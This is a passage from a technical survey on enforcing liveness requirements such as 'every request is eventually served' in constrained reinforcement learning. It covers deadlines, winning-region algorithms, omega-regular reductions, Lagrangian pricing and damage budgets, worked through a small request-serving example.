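Restarting the timer at 0 after every miss works in both cases, since a request that is still waiting then incurs another cost every k steps. Restarting also recovers the original requirement if, in every window of k steps and whatever happened before, the probability that a waiting request goes unanswered is at most some δ below 1. The probability that a request waits through j windows is then at most δʲ, which goes to zero as j grows, so every request gets an answer with probability 1, even if the run contains infinitely many missed deadlines.

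The phrase "whatever happened before" is essential because a limit on the average number of misses would allow the agent to abandon one request in a thousand if it served the rest promptly. The expected cost in an ordinary constrained MDP is an average of this kind, and discounting gives later misses even less weight.

### Deriving the bound from the system

Some systems already have a bound, so adding a deadline changes nothing. Tran, Konnov and Widder (2021) use such bounds in *A Case Study on Parametric Verification of Failure Detectors* to verify a failure detector, an algorithm that tells the computers in a network which of the others have crashed. Every computer regularly sends "alive" messages. If a computer hears nothing from another for longer than a timeout, it suspects a crash. If a message then arrives, it withdraws the suspicion and increases the timeout by 1.

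One liveness requirement is that working computers eventually suspect every crashed computer permanently. Tran and colleagues add a variable to the model that counts the steps after a crash while the receiver suspects nothing. They then look for a number g′ for which this safety property holds: whenever the counter reaches g′, the receiver suspects the sender. The number g′ depends only on the model's assumed limits on message delay and on how long a working computer can go without taking a step.

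Working computers must also eventually stop suspecting each other. Here the bound is on the timeout, which a computer increases only after wrongly suspecting another. Once the timeout reaches a certain value g, messages from working senders always arrive in time, so the mistakes stop. Like k-liveness, this method bounds how many times something goes wrong without specifying when the last mistake happens.

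Tran and colleagues proved both properties for arbitrary values of the two limits with Ivy, an interactive theorem prover. The slowest proof took 44 seconds to check, though learning the tool and finding the proofs took about four weeks. The argument requires that the limits exist. If messages can take arbitrarily long, they might always arrive after the timeout, and the false suspicions might never end. The request example similarly has no bound because SERVE can fail any number of times in a row.

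Mandal and colleagues also checked a bounded property to verify liveness, but their bound applied to progress towards the goal. Their spacecraft controller sometimes moved away from the target before turning round, so they checked that after some number k of steps, either the distance to the target or the speed had fallen by at least a fixed amount ε. They measured both by adding the absolute values of the horizontal and vertical components, which kept the formulas simple enough for the verifier.

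This guarantees that the craft eventually moves towards the target. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling by ε until it became negative, which is impossible. Mandal and colleagues checked positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis. They divided this space into 71 regions and, using a tool that verifies neural networks, found a suitable k in every one. The largest k was 12 and the median was 3. Regions near the target were the hardest, and the slowest took about 72 minutes.

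Mandal and colleagues had to change the controller before the proof succeeded. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the verifier found states from which the craft drifted away for many steps. They reduced the layers to 20 neurons each and changed the reward to favour direct approaches. They point out that their result still doesn't prove docking, because a craft that starts to approach might stop or turn back. Docking would follow if an approaching craft always got at least ε closer within some number of steps, but they leave the proof of this to future work.

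A certificate gives a more complete guarantee and also provides a deadline. It is a function V that assigns a number to each state. V is at most β at the start, never falls below γ, and decreases by at least ε at every step until the craft reaches the goal. The craft must then arrive within (β − γ)/ε steps, because otherwise V would fall below γ. Another condition on V keeps the craft out of unsafe states. Mandal and colleagues train the certificate together with the controller and report that such certificates provide both safety and liveness guarantees for docking. But no such certificate exists for the request example, because a failed SERVE leads from P back to P, and V(P) can't be smaller than itself.

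### Limits on repetition, speed and episode length

A designer can also set a deadline on the agent's own behaviour instead of on the event. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) adds hand-written rules that override a neural network's decisions. One rule blocks an output once after the network has chosen it three times in a row, so the network has to use its next-best choice. Katz applies a similar rule to Custard, a system that chooses how fast to send data over a network, because Custard might settle on a low rate and never test whether more bandwidth was available. If Custard's inputs and outputs stay the same for ten rounds, the rule blocks the previous output.

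An agent controls its own choices, so a rule limiting those choices can hold with probability 1 even when no deadline on the event can. In the request example, blocking WORK after three repeats forces a SERVE at every fourth step, so the request is eventually done with probability 1. After 12 steps, the agent has had three tries and its miss probability is 0.001, the same as with a deadline of k = 12. But its discounted reward is only about 2.9, compared with 6.1 under the deadline, because the tries come early instead of at the end.

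The rule also works here only because SERVE is the one alternative to WORK. If there were a third, useless action, the agent could switch to that instead. In Custard's case, blocking the current rate guarantees a different rate, but that rate might be lower. Katz also warns that override rules can conflict. If one rule requires a certain output for the current input and another blocks it after three repeats, the system has no permitted output left and stops. A model checker can search for such deadlocks whenever someone adds a rule. Instead of using a fixed count, Katz mentions, the rule could block the output with a small probability at every step. The block would then eventually happen with probability 1, but the wait would have no fixed length.

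*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) replaces arrival with continued movement. Its liveness property requires the system's state to keep changing, for instance by keeping a robot's speed above a threshold. By the usual definitions this is a safety property, since one reading below the threshold violates it. A robot can satisfy it without ever arriving, by driving in circles at full speed, or violate it and still arrive, by stopping briefly to let someone pass. The property is also not enforced as a constraint. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each monitored quantity above its threshold, and a separate verified controller takes over when the agent's action might lead to an unsafe state. The method therefore guarantees that the system avoids unsafe states, but not that it keeps moving.

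The most common substitute is the time limit on a training episode. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how such a limit can go wrong. The simulated pedestrians should reach their goals with as little energy as possible, but standing still also uses energy. If the episode is short, standing still until the end can use less energy than walking, so the best policy is never to set off. Making the episode more than twice as long as the walk takes at the optimal speed prevents this but slows training. The paper instead adds a penalty at the end for any pedestrian who hasn't arrived. In one version, the penalty equals the energy needed to walk the remaining distance in a straight line at the optimal speed.

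Using the end of the episode as the deadline is adequate for a single goal that is present from the start. It works poorly for a response property because the deadline doesn't depend on when p held. In an episode of 100 steps, a request at step 0 gets 100 steps and a request at step 99 gets one. The penalty for missing the deadline is also finite, so an agent will accept it whenever failing gains more reward than the penalty removes.

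### Deadlines and the duty to rescue

The master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) discusses a case where the environment sets the deadline. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, or the robot may collide with them and push them in. In several of the test environments, a person in the water drowns after 15 steps. Dargasz suggests that the state include the time each person has left before drowning, which plays the same role as the timer in the product MDP. A constrained MDP can then assign a cost of 1 whenever someone drowns.

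In a variant of the scenario, people can't get out of the water by themselves but never drown. The duty to get them out eventually is now a liveness property, and Dargasz concludes that safety constraints alone can't enforce it. This is right if the constraint has to match the duty exactly. But a constraint that requires a rescue within, say, 20 steps would enforce the duty whenever the robot can meet that deadline, though it would also rule out slower rescues that the duty allows. The conclusion holds without qualification only where no such deadline is acceptable or achievable.

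With a deadline, the rescue and the rule against pushing anyone off the bridge are both safety properties by definition, but they differ in what the robot has to do to satisfy them. As Dargasz points out, the robot can satisfy the rule against pushing by avoiding certain actions, and if the robot weren't there, nobody could violate it. To prevent a drowning, the robot has to abandon its delivery, find the person and arrive in time. Few courses of action achieve this, so the robot has to explore systematically to learn one. A deadline gives a constrained learner an error state to avoid, but avoiding it can be as hard as learning the original task.

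Dargasz also considers replacing "rescue people as quickly as possible" with "rescue people before they drown". Under the deadline rule, if there is enough time, the robot can wait for someone to leave the bridge instead of pushing past. But the robot also has no reason to hurry within the deadline, or to help someone who isn't going to drown. Dargasz therefore proposes keeping both rules and ranking them: rescue before drowning comes first, then not pushing anyone, then rescue as quickly as possible. The last rule covers people who are in no danger, because a robot that helps them as soon as it can will also help them eventually. Dargasz doesn't test this arrangement and leaves it to future work.

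## Why the loop test fails under chance, and avoiding dead ends instead

A deadline needs a number k that the original requirement doesn't contain. Loop detection gives a learner an error state without such a number, but in an MDP it rejects policies that satisfy the requirement. Dead-end avoidance also needs no deadline, and it allows for chance, but it enforces only part of the requirement.

### A failed SERVE trips the loop test

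In the request example, suppose the agent always chooses SERVE and the first attempt fails. The run is in P at step 0 and again at step 1, with the request still pending. The state-recording translation counts this as an error because the system could repeat the loop forever. Its counterexample is the run P, P, P, …, in which every SERVE fails. That run is possible but has probability 0, so the agent still reaches D with probability 1, or "almost surely".

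A monitor that entered its error state at the first such repeat would in effect set a very short deadline. P is the only state in which the request is pending, so the run would have to reach D in one step, and even an agent that always chooses SERVE would fail one time in ten. If an environment has n states in which the request can be pending, a run that leaves the request pending for n steps must repeat one of them, so the monitor would impose a deadline of at most n steps.

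Under a stationary policy, which chooses based only on the current state, each pass round a given loop has the same probability r. The probability of n passes in succession is rⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows unless r = 1. For the loop from P to P, r is 1 under WORK and 0.1 under SERVE. A test that uses only the states gives the same result in both cases.

A run could also avoid q by switching between several loops, so a correct test has to look at a whole set of states. Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, a run almost surely ends up in a closed set, where it stays forever and keeps returning to every state. The policy has a positive probability of never reaching q exactly when it can enter a closed set without having passed through q. P forms a closed set by itself under WORK, but not under SERVE, because the run can then leave for D. Since this depends on the policy, a designer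 can't mark P as an error state in advance. A designer can mark a dead end in advance, because no policy leads from it to q.

### Safety and liveness with probabilities

In an environment with chance events, a requirement usually concerns a probability. For example, the agent must reach D with probability 1, or a machine may break with probability at most 0.001. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends Alpern and Schneider's definitions to such requirements for Markov chains, which have probabilities but no choice of actions. Fixing the policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain.

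A tree replaces the single run. It branches at each step into the possible next states, with a probability on each branch, so its first n levels show everything that can happen in n steps. A requirement is a safety property if every violation can be detected from some finite number of levels, whatever the tree looks like further down. It is a liveness property if every finite tree can be extended to meet the requirement.

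An upper bound on the probability of reaching a state, such as "the machine breaks with probability at most 0.5", is a safety property. As n grows, the probability that the machine breaks within n steps rises towards the probability that it ever breaks. If the probability that it ever breaks is above 0.5, then for some n the probability that it breaks within n steps is also above 0.5, and the first n levels are enough to prove the violation.

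A lower bound, such as "the run reaches D with probability at least 0.5", is a liveness property because the branches that have not reached D in the first n levels could all still reach it later.

Whether the bound is strict matters, because Katoen and colleagues show that "probability below 0.5" is not a safety property. In their example, a chain stays in its first state with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to b or c, with probability 0.4 each. The probability of reaching b within n steps is 0.5·(1 − 0.2ⁿ), which is below 0.5 for every n. But the probability of ever reaching b is 0.5, so the chain violates the strict bound even though no finite part of the tree shows the violation.

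In these terms, a deadline with a permitted miss probability δ is a safety property, because it puts an upper bound on the probability of reaching the monitor's error state. The requirement to reach D with probability 1 is a liveness property, because it puts a lower bound on the probability of reaching D. The loop test checks a stronger requirement, that every possible run reaches D. Always choosing SERVE fails this test even though it reaches D with probability 1.

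A learner observes runs instead of trees, so it usually needs many runs to estimate whether a bound holds. An upper bound of zero is an exception, because a single run that reaches the forbidden state shows that the bound is violated. Dead-end avoidance uses such a bound.

### Finding the winning region

To reach q almost surely, an agent has to avoid dead ends and any state in which every useful action risks leading to one. The remaining states form the winning region, from which some policy reaches q almost surely. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) computes this region for MDPs whose transition probabilities are uncertain. For an ordinary finite MDP, the three-step algorithm treats states in which q holds as absorbing, since nothing that happens after q can affect F q.

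1. Delete every state from which the remaining actions can't lead to q.
2. Delete every action that may lead to a deleted state, however small the probability. If a state has no actions left, delete it too and repeat this step.
3. Go back to step 1, and stop when it finds nothing to delete.

What remains is the winning region, together with the actions that are certain to keep the run inside it.

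These deletions never remove a state or action that a successful policy could use. A policy can't succeed from a state with no path to q, and an action that may lead to such a state gives the policy a positive probability of failure. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) states the same principle for a more general model, where removing a losing state leaves the winning region unchanged.

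Asadi and colleagues use a five-state example to show why the algorithm has to repeat its steps. The target is s₅. In each of s₁, s₂ and s₃, action a leads to the target or to the next state in the chain, with roughly equal probability. Action b, which is also available in s₁ and s₂, leaves the state unchanged. The only action in s₄ is b, so s₄ is a dead end.

| Round | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
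| 1 | s₄, then s₃ | s₄ has no path to s₅, and the only action in s₃ may lead to s₄ |
| 2 | s₂ | action a may now lead to the deleted s₃, and b never leaves s₂ |
| 3 | s₁ | action a may now lead to the deleted s₂, and b never leaves s₁ |

Only the target remains. An agent in s₁ has about an even chance of reaching the target at the next step, but it can't reach it with probability 1. For longer chains of the same kind, the number of rounds needed is proportional to the number of states.

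If the algorithm stops early, its output may still contain losing states, as it would here after round 1. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) notes that the earlier algorithms all worked by finding losing states, so they identified the winning ones only at the end. The paper introduces an algorithm that finds some winning and some losing states as it runs.

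The method extends to the response property G(p → F q) if the state includes the `pending` bit. The target states are then those with no pending request. New requests may arrive in these states, so they are no longer absorbing, and step 2 can delete them too. After the last round, every remaining state has an action that stays in the region, and the run can always reach a target state again.

### The request example with RUSH

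Suppose the agent has a third action in P, RUSH, which earns more than WORK but may break the machine. If the machine breaks, it stays in a broken state B forever, and the request never gets done.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | WORK | 1 | P |
| P | SERVE | 0 | D with probability 0.9, otherwise P |
| P | RUSH | 2 | B with probability 0.05, otherwise P |
| D | any | 0 | D |
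| B | any | 0 | B |

Without a constraint, the policy with the highest discounted reward is to choose RUSH until the machine breaks. Its reward is 2/(1 − 0.9 · 0.95), or about 13.8, compared with 10 for choosing WORK forever. Under the RUSH policy, the machine almost surely breaks with the request still pending.

In its first round, the algorithm deletes B, which has no path to D, and then RUSH, which may lead to B, leaving WORK and SERVE as the actions in P. In the second round, SERVE still leads from P to D, so the algorithm stops with the winning region {P, D}. "Never leave {P, D}" is a safety constraint with B as its error state. If the constraint has to hold with probability 1, the agent can never choose RUSH.

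But an agent that chooses WORK forever also stays in {P, D}. The full requirement is that, with probability 1, the machine stays unbroken until the run reaches D. Under the decomposition in *Probably Safe or Live*, the safety part requires only that, with probability 1, the machine either stays unbroken until the run reaches D or stays unbroken forever. Endless WORK satisfies the safety part because the machine stays unbroken forever, but it does not ensure that the run reaches D.

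*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) restricts an MDP to its winning region in the same way, as a first step towards maximising reward under a liveness constraint. It also cites a theorem that a feasible safety constraint always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. For {P, D}, that policy chooses WORK forever, so a learner that solved the safety problem perfectly would never serve the request.

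Deleting WORK as well would force the agent to serve, but it would also forbid policies that satisfy the requirement, such as working for ten steps and then choosing SERVE until it succeeds. Any rule that only lists the permitted actions for each state must either let the agent choose WORK in P forever or rule out harmless delays like this one.

The algorithm also doesn't account for how unlikely a failure is. Suppose SERVE had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the machine. The first round would delete SERVE along with RUSH, and the second would delete P, because WORK alone never leads to D. The winning region would be {D}, so the requirement would be infeasible from the start. In such an environment, the designer has to accept a small probability of failure, and the algorithm can't identify which actions stay within that limit.

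### Giving every remaining action a positive probability

One way to make the agent reach q, as well as avoid dead ends, is to have it choose at random among the remaining actions. In a finite MDP, a stationary policy that gives every remaining action a positive probability reaches q almost surely from every state in the winning region.

To prove this, let N be the number of states in the region where q doesn't hold. Let μ be the smallest positive probability of moving from one state in the region to another in a single step under the policy. There are finitely many such probabilities, so μ is above zero.

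From any state in the region, the remaining actions offer a path to q of at most N steps, since a shortest path never repeats a state. The policy gives each of those actions a positive probability, so the run follows the path with probability at least μᴺ. If it doesn't reach q within N steps, it is still in the region, because no remaining action leads outside, and it again has at least the same chance. Therefore

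$$\Pr(\text{no } q \text{ within } jN \text{ steps}) \le (1-\mu^N)^j$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as j grows, so the run reaches q with probability 1.

In the request example, if the agent chooses WORK with probability 0.99 and SERVE with probability 0.01, it moves from P to D with probability 0.009 at each step and waits 111 steps on average. With more states, the wait can be far longer. For example, each position in a corridor of 20 steps might have one action that advances the agent and one that sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability needs 20 advances in a row to reach the end, which takes about two million steps on average. It still gets there almost surely, so a guarantee with probability 1 can be of little practical use by itself.

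Asadi and colleagues prove that a suitable policy can take a single fixed action in each state instead of choosing at random. The proof works as before if each chosen action has a chance of bringing the run one step closer to q, as SERVE does in P.

The policy does need to be stationary, or at least its probabilities mustn't shrink too quickly. Suppose the agent chooses SERVE with probability 1/(t + 2)² at step t and otherwise chooses WORK. SERVE has a positive probability at every step, but the probability that the agent never chooses it is

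$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This matters for learners that explore less and less as training goes on. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which builds shields from winning regions, proves a version of the result for agents that can't fully observe the state. It requires the policy to be fair, which roughly means that the policy takes every permitted action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often. According to the paper, most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they randomise over all actions. The agent above also randomises, but it isn't fair because its probability of choosing SERVE shrinks too fast. With a probability of 1/(t + 2), it would choose SERVE infinitely often if the request stayed pending forever.

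An infinite state space can cause the same failure even under a stationary policy. If every failed attempt led to a new state where the next attempt was less likely to succeed, there might be no smallest probability μ, and the run could stay pending forever with positive probability.

### Reducing any omega-regular requirement to reaching a state

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn any omega-regular requirement into a requirement to reach a single state almost surely. The construction starts with a Büchi automaton, a state machine with some transitions marked as accepting. A run satisfies the requirement if the automaton can take accepting transitions infinitely often while reading it. For the response property, the automaton only has to track whether a request is pending, and it takes an accepting transition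 at every step when none is.

The construction takes the product of the MDP and the automaton and adds an absorbing state t. Each accepting transition now leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, where 0 < ζ < 1, and otherwise proceeds as before. A run that would take accepting transitions forever almost surely reaches t, because each of those transitions has the same positive probability of leading there. A run that settles in a closed set without accepting transitions can no longer reach t.

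With ζ = 0.99 in the request example, each step in D has a 1 per cent chance of leading to t. An agent that always chooses SERVE almost surely reaches D and then t, while one that always chooses WORK never reaches t. The winning-region algorithm applies unchanged, with t as the target.

A simpler approach would reward every accepting transition, but this favours frequent acceptance over certain acceptance. Suppose one policy always takes an accepting transition every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking any. The first earns an average of 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, so maximising average reward would select the policy that fails half the time. With the extra state, the first policy reaches t with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5.

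A run may take a few accepting transitions before it settles in a closed set that has none, and it may reach t on the way. The probability of reaching t can therefore exceed the probability of satisfying the requirement. Hahn and colleagues prove that the excess is at most (1 − ζ)·f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. For a requirement that must hold almost surely, any ζ works in theory, since a policy that can enter a bad closed set always has some chance of missing t. If the best achievable probability is below 1, ζ must be close enough to 1 for the learner to rank the policies correctly.

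In practice, ζ can matter in the almost-sure case too. If a run takes 20 accepting transitions before it enters a bad set, then with ζ = 0.5 it has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing t, which a learner can hardly distinguish from zero. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a 41-state model with two strategies, one of which takes many accepting transitions early but eventually fails. For small ζ, the learning algorithm rated the two equally and mixed them, so it satisfied the requirement half the time. For ζ close enough to 1, it chose the right one.

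Learning the probability of reaching t also doesn't determine whether to choose WORK or SERVE. Both have value 1 in P, because an agent that works now can still serve later. Hahn and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a one-state example, and their tool, Mungojerrie, resolves it by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value. When that value is 1, these are exactly the actions that the deletion algorithm keeps, so the positive-probability argument explains why the random policy succeeds. Hahn and colleagues tested the tool on 21 models, and a model checker confirmed the learned probabilities, but the largest model had only 122 states.

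### What the automaton must satisfy

The reduction works only if the agent can operate the automaton without knowing the future. A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions for the same input, and it accepts a sequence if some series of choices leads to acceptance. In the product MDP, the agent must make these choices as the run unfolds.

In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hahn, Perez and colleagues give an automaton that must guess at each step whether the next symbol will be a or b. Every sequence has a correct series of guesses, so the automaton accepts them all. But if a fair coin determines the symbols, the agent can't keep guessing correctly, and its probability of acceptance is 0 when it should be 1. They call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals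 the best probability of satisfying the requirement.

Deterministic automata always qualify because they make no guesses, and the response property has such an automaton. But no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG goal, which requires the run to eventually enter the goal and stay there. The 2018 reduction therefore uses limit-deterministic automata, which make no more guesses once they have taken an accepting transition. For FG goal, such an automaton guesses the moment from which the run will stay in the goal. If the agent guesses too early and then leaves the goal, the automaton gets stuck, which creates a dead end in the product even if the environment has none.

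Limit-deterministic automata are good for MDPs only if they meet certain further conditions. The usual constructions meet them but can give the agent many ways to guess wrongly. The 2019 work constructs "slim" automata with at most two choices per input, and its experiments suggest that learning benefits from automata that allow fewer wrong choices or let the agent correct them. Size is another obstacle, because a larger automaton makes the product MDP larger. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025) introduces a method for shrinking these automata and reports significant reductions on requirements from more than eight sources.

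### What the designer must know about the transitions

The deletion algorithm depends only on which transitions are possible. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) makes the same point about finding the states whose highest probability of reaching a target is 0 or 1, which takes polynomial time. The designer therefore needs to know that RUSH can break the machine and that SERVE can succeed, but not whether RUSH breaks it once in 20 attempts or once in a billion.

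If the designer's model omits the transition from P to B, the algorithm keeps RUSH, and the constraint doesn't protect the machine. If the model omits the transition from P to D, the algorithm deletes P and wrongly reports that the task is impossible. If the model includes a transition to D that doesn't exist, the algorithm keeps P although it is a dead end, and the agent can stay there forever without an error. The cautious approach is to treat a doubtful transition as possible when it leads towards a dead end and as impossible when it leads towards q.

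The full version of the algorithm by Asadi and colleagues does this for a range of transition probabilities. It counts an action as progress only if the action has a positive chance of progress under every distribution in the range, and it deletes an action that could lead to a deleted state under at least one of them. If the range for SERVE's success probability is 0.5 to 0.95, P stays in the winning region, but if the range includes 0, P drops out.

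In their tests on models with up to 10,000 states, this algorithm solved 426 of 432 problems within a minute each. An existing method could handle only 288 of the problems and solved 81 of them, while the new algorithm solved 283 of the same set. However, the existing method computes long-run averages, which is more than the task requires.

Finding a suitable policy is much harder when the agent can't fully observe the state. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) shows that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy without memory can reach the target almost surely.

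A learner that starts without the transition graph has to discover it by acting. If it tries RUSH 50 times, it has about an 8 per cent chance of never seeing the machine break. Otherwise, it learns of the danger by breaking the machine. The reduction to the extra state t doesn't require the graph, since the learner estimates the probability of reaching t from experience. But the reduction doesn't keep the learner out of dead ends during training, because the learner finds out that B is a dead end only by entering it.

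## How a constrained learner enforces an error state

Deadlines and dead ends both create an error state in the product MDP that a run can never leave. The learner still has to weigh reward against the risk of entering this state. Most methods express that risk as an expected cost, but some forbid the error or give the agent a risk budget that it uses up during the run.

### A cost of 1 on entry

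The simplest encoding charges a cost of 1 at the step where the run enters the error state and nothing at any other step. A run can enter only once, so its total cost is 1 if it violates the requirement and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] = 1\cdot\Pr(\text{error}) + 0\cdot\Pr(\text{no error}) = \Pr(\text{error})$$

A limit on the expected cost is therefore a limit on the violation probability. In the request example, the limit is the acceptable miss probability, δ = 0.001.

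The result changes if every step in the error state adds 1 to the cost. In an episode of 100 steps, a miss at step 20 would then add 80, and a limit of 0.001 would allow only one such miss in 80,000 runs. Wachi and colleagues point out that the expected number of visits to unsafe states is never smaller than the probability of visiting one. Limiting the number of visits is therefore safe, but it can be much stricter than the designer intended.

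### What discounting does to the limit

Most learning algorithms discount costs in the same way as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error at step 20 has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A limit of 0.001 on the discounted cost then allows a true miss rate of 0.001/0.12, or about 0.8 per cent. The error grows quickly with the deadline:

| Deadline k | Weight of a miss | True miss rate allowed by a limit of 0.001 |
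|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.29% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 19% |
| 66 or more | below 0.001 | 100% |

With a deadline of 50 steps, the agent could meet this limit while missing almost one request in five. With a deadline of 66 steps or more, it could choose WORK forever and still meet the limit.

For a single request, the designer can correct the limit by multiplying it by 0.9ᵏ. This doesn't work when requests keep arriving, because the weight depends on when the miss occurs. If a request arrives at step 100 and has a deadline of 20 steps, a miss occurs at step 120 and weighs about 0.000003.

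The cost can also have its own discount factor, as in the formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare. With a factor of 0.999, an error at step 20 has a weight of 0.98. However, the learner can then no longer combine reward and cost into a single discounted sum. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) also point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

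In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli use a third remedy called eventual discounting. The learner assigns a cost of 1 to every step in the error state and discounts only those steps. With a factor of 0.9, every violating run has a total cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, whether the error comes at step 5 or step 500. The expected cost is then exactly ten times the violation probability. The usual convergence proof doesn't apply, because it relies on discounting at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli instead use results for shortest-path problems, which require that a safe policy exist.

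### Pricing the error with a Lagrange multiplier

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a price. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a number of at least 0 called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, provided that reward and cost have the same discount factor. The learner finds a suitable λ by repeating three steps:

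1. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost J_c from recent runs.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small positive step size.

If the agent violates the constraint too often, the price rises. If it is more careful than necessary, the price falls.

In the request example with k = 10, the best policy saves its tries at SERVE for the end. One more try gives up one step of WORK and reduces the miss probability by 90 per cent. Comparing the two shows how many tries the agent makes at each price. These figures charge λ for a miss without discounting it:

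| Multiplier λ | Tries at SERVE | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.43 to 4.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4.8 to 53 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 53 to 590 | 3 | 0.001 |

For a limit of 0.001, any λ between 53 and 590 gives the right policy, and λ stops changing once it enters that range. A limit of 0.005 is harder to match, because two tries miss too often and three miss less often than necessary.

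Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 10, and the learner finds the best policy and its exact cost in every round. The first update raises λ to 9.95. The agent then makes two tries, and its miss rate exceeds the limit by 0.005, so each further update adds only 0.05. λ takes more than 860 updates to reach 53. After that, it rises by 0.05 after each round with two tries and falls by 0.04 after each round with three. The agent makes two tries in four rounds out of nine and three in the other five, for an average miss rate of 0.005.

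None of the policies in this sequence has a miss rate of 0.005. If the designer stops training after the wrong round, the agent misses one request in a hundred, which is twice the limit. A single policy that met the limit exactly would still meet it only on average over runs. The method also gives no protection early in training, because at λ = 0 the agent never serves the request.

If the learner discounts the penalty, the thresholds in the table become about 2.9 times as large. For a single deadline this is harmless as long as step 2 counts actual misses, because λ rises further. If step 2 also uses the discounted cost, λ settles at a value that allows too many misses.

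### Why Bellman's principle can fail

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are the best ones for the resulting state. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision process* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) discusses a known counterexample for constrained problems.

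A run starts in state i. With probability 0.5 it enters a branch where the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.2, and otherwise it moves to state j. In j, the agent chooses between action a, which costs 20 units and has a 0.05 probability of an unsafe outcome, and action b, which costs 10 units and has a 0.1 probability. The overall probability of an unsafe outcome must be at most 0.125.

| Start | Risk if the agent chooses a in j | Risk if the agent chooses b in j | Best allowed action |
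|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.125 | 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.15 | a |
| j | 0.05 | 0.1 | b |

The best action in j therefore depends on where the run began, even though the situation in j is the same either way. If the run began in i, the agent must be careful in j to offset the risk in the other branch.

With a fixed λ, the problem is unconstrained, so there is no conflict. If λ is above 200, a is the better action in j for every run. But λ must be at least 200 for runs that start in i, while 0 is enough for runs that start in j, so no single value is best for both.

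Misra and colleagues note that work on constrained learning commonly assumes that the environment and policy form a "unichain", meaning that all runs settle in the same set of recurring states. A product MDP with an absorbing error state and an absorbing success state breaks this assumption. Their method gives each state its own multiplier and treats learning as a game in which the policy minimizes the combined cost and the multipliers maximize it.

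### Hard constraints and damage budgets

A limit on the average cost is unsuitable when no run may fail. One of the formulations in Wachi and colleagues' survey instead requires the discounted cost of a run to stay at or below a threshold ξ with probability 1. If entering the error state costs 1 and ξ is 0, no run may enter it. This holds despite discounting, because even a late error has a positive cost. But with ξ = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.9, a run could enter the error state at step 66 or later and still satisfy the constraint.

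To enforce an undiscounted budget, the learner can add the remaining amount to the state. Let B(s) be the smallest budget that is certain to be enough from state s under some policy. If m(s, a, s′) is the damage done by a transition, B is the smallest non-negative solution of

$$B(s) = \min_a \max_{s'}\left[m(s,a,s') + B(s')\right]$$

where the maximum covers every next state with positive probability. The agent may choose an action only if its remaining budget covers the worst possible outcome. With a budget of 0, this rule keeps it out of every state from which it can't be certain to avoid the error.

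Larger budgets suit a monitor that restarts after each miss, where a budget of 3 would allow three misses per run. In the request example, no finite budget is enough, because SERVE can fail any number of times in a row. If SERVE could never fail more than twice in a row, a deadline of three steps would need no budget.

Only the set of possible outcomes matters here, but a learner has to discover it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites a 2022 result showing how many samples from a simulator are enough to learn the minimum budget. The result assumes a known lower bound on every non-zero probability. If that bound is 0.01, for example, 459 trials of an action have a 99 per cent chance of revealing any given outcome. Without such a bound, an outcome could be too rare to appear reliably in any fixed number of trials.

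The same overview describes two related methods by Sootla and colleagues. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the objective to target a probability of 1, while Simmer varies the budget during training.

### When a changed reward is enough

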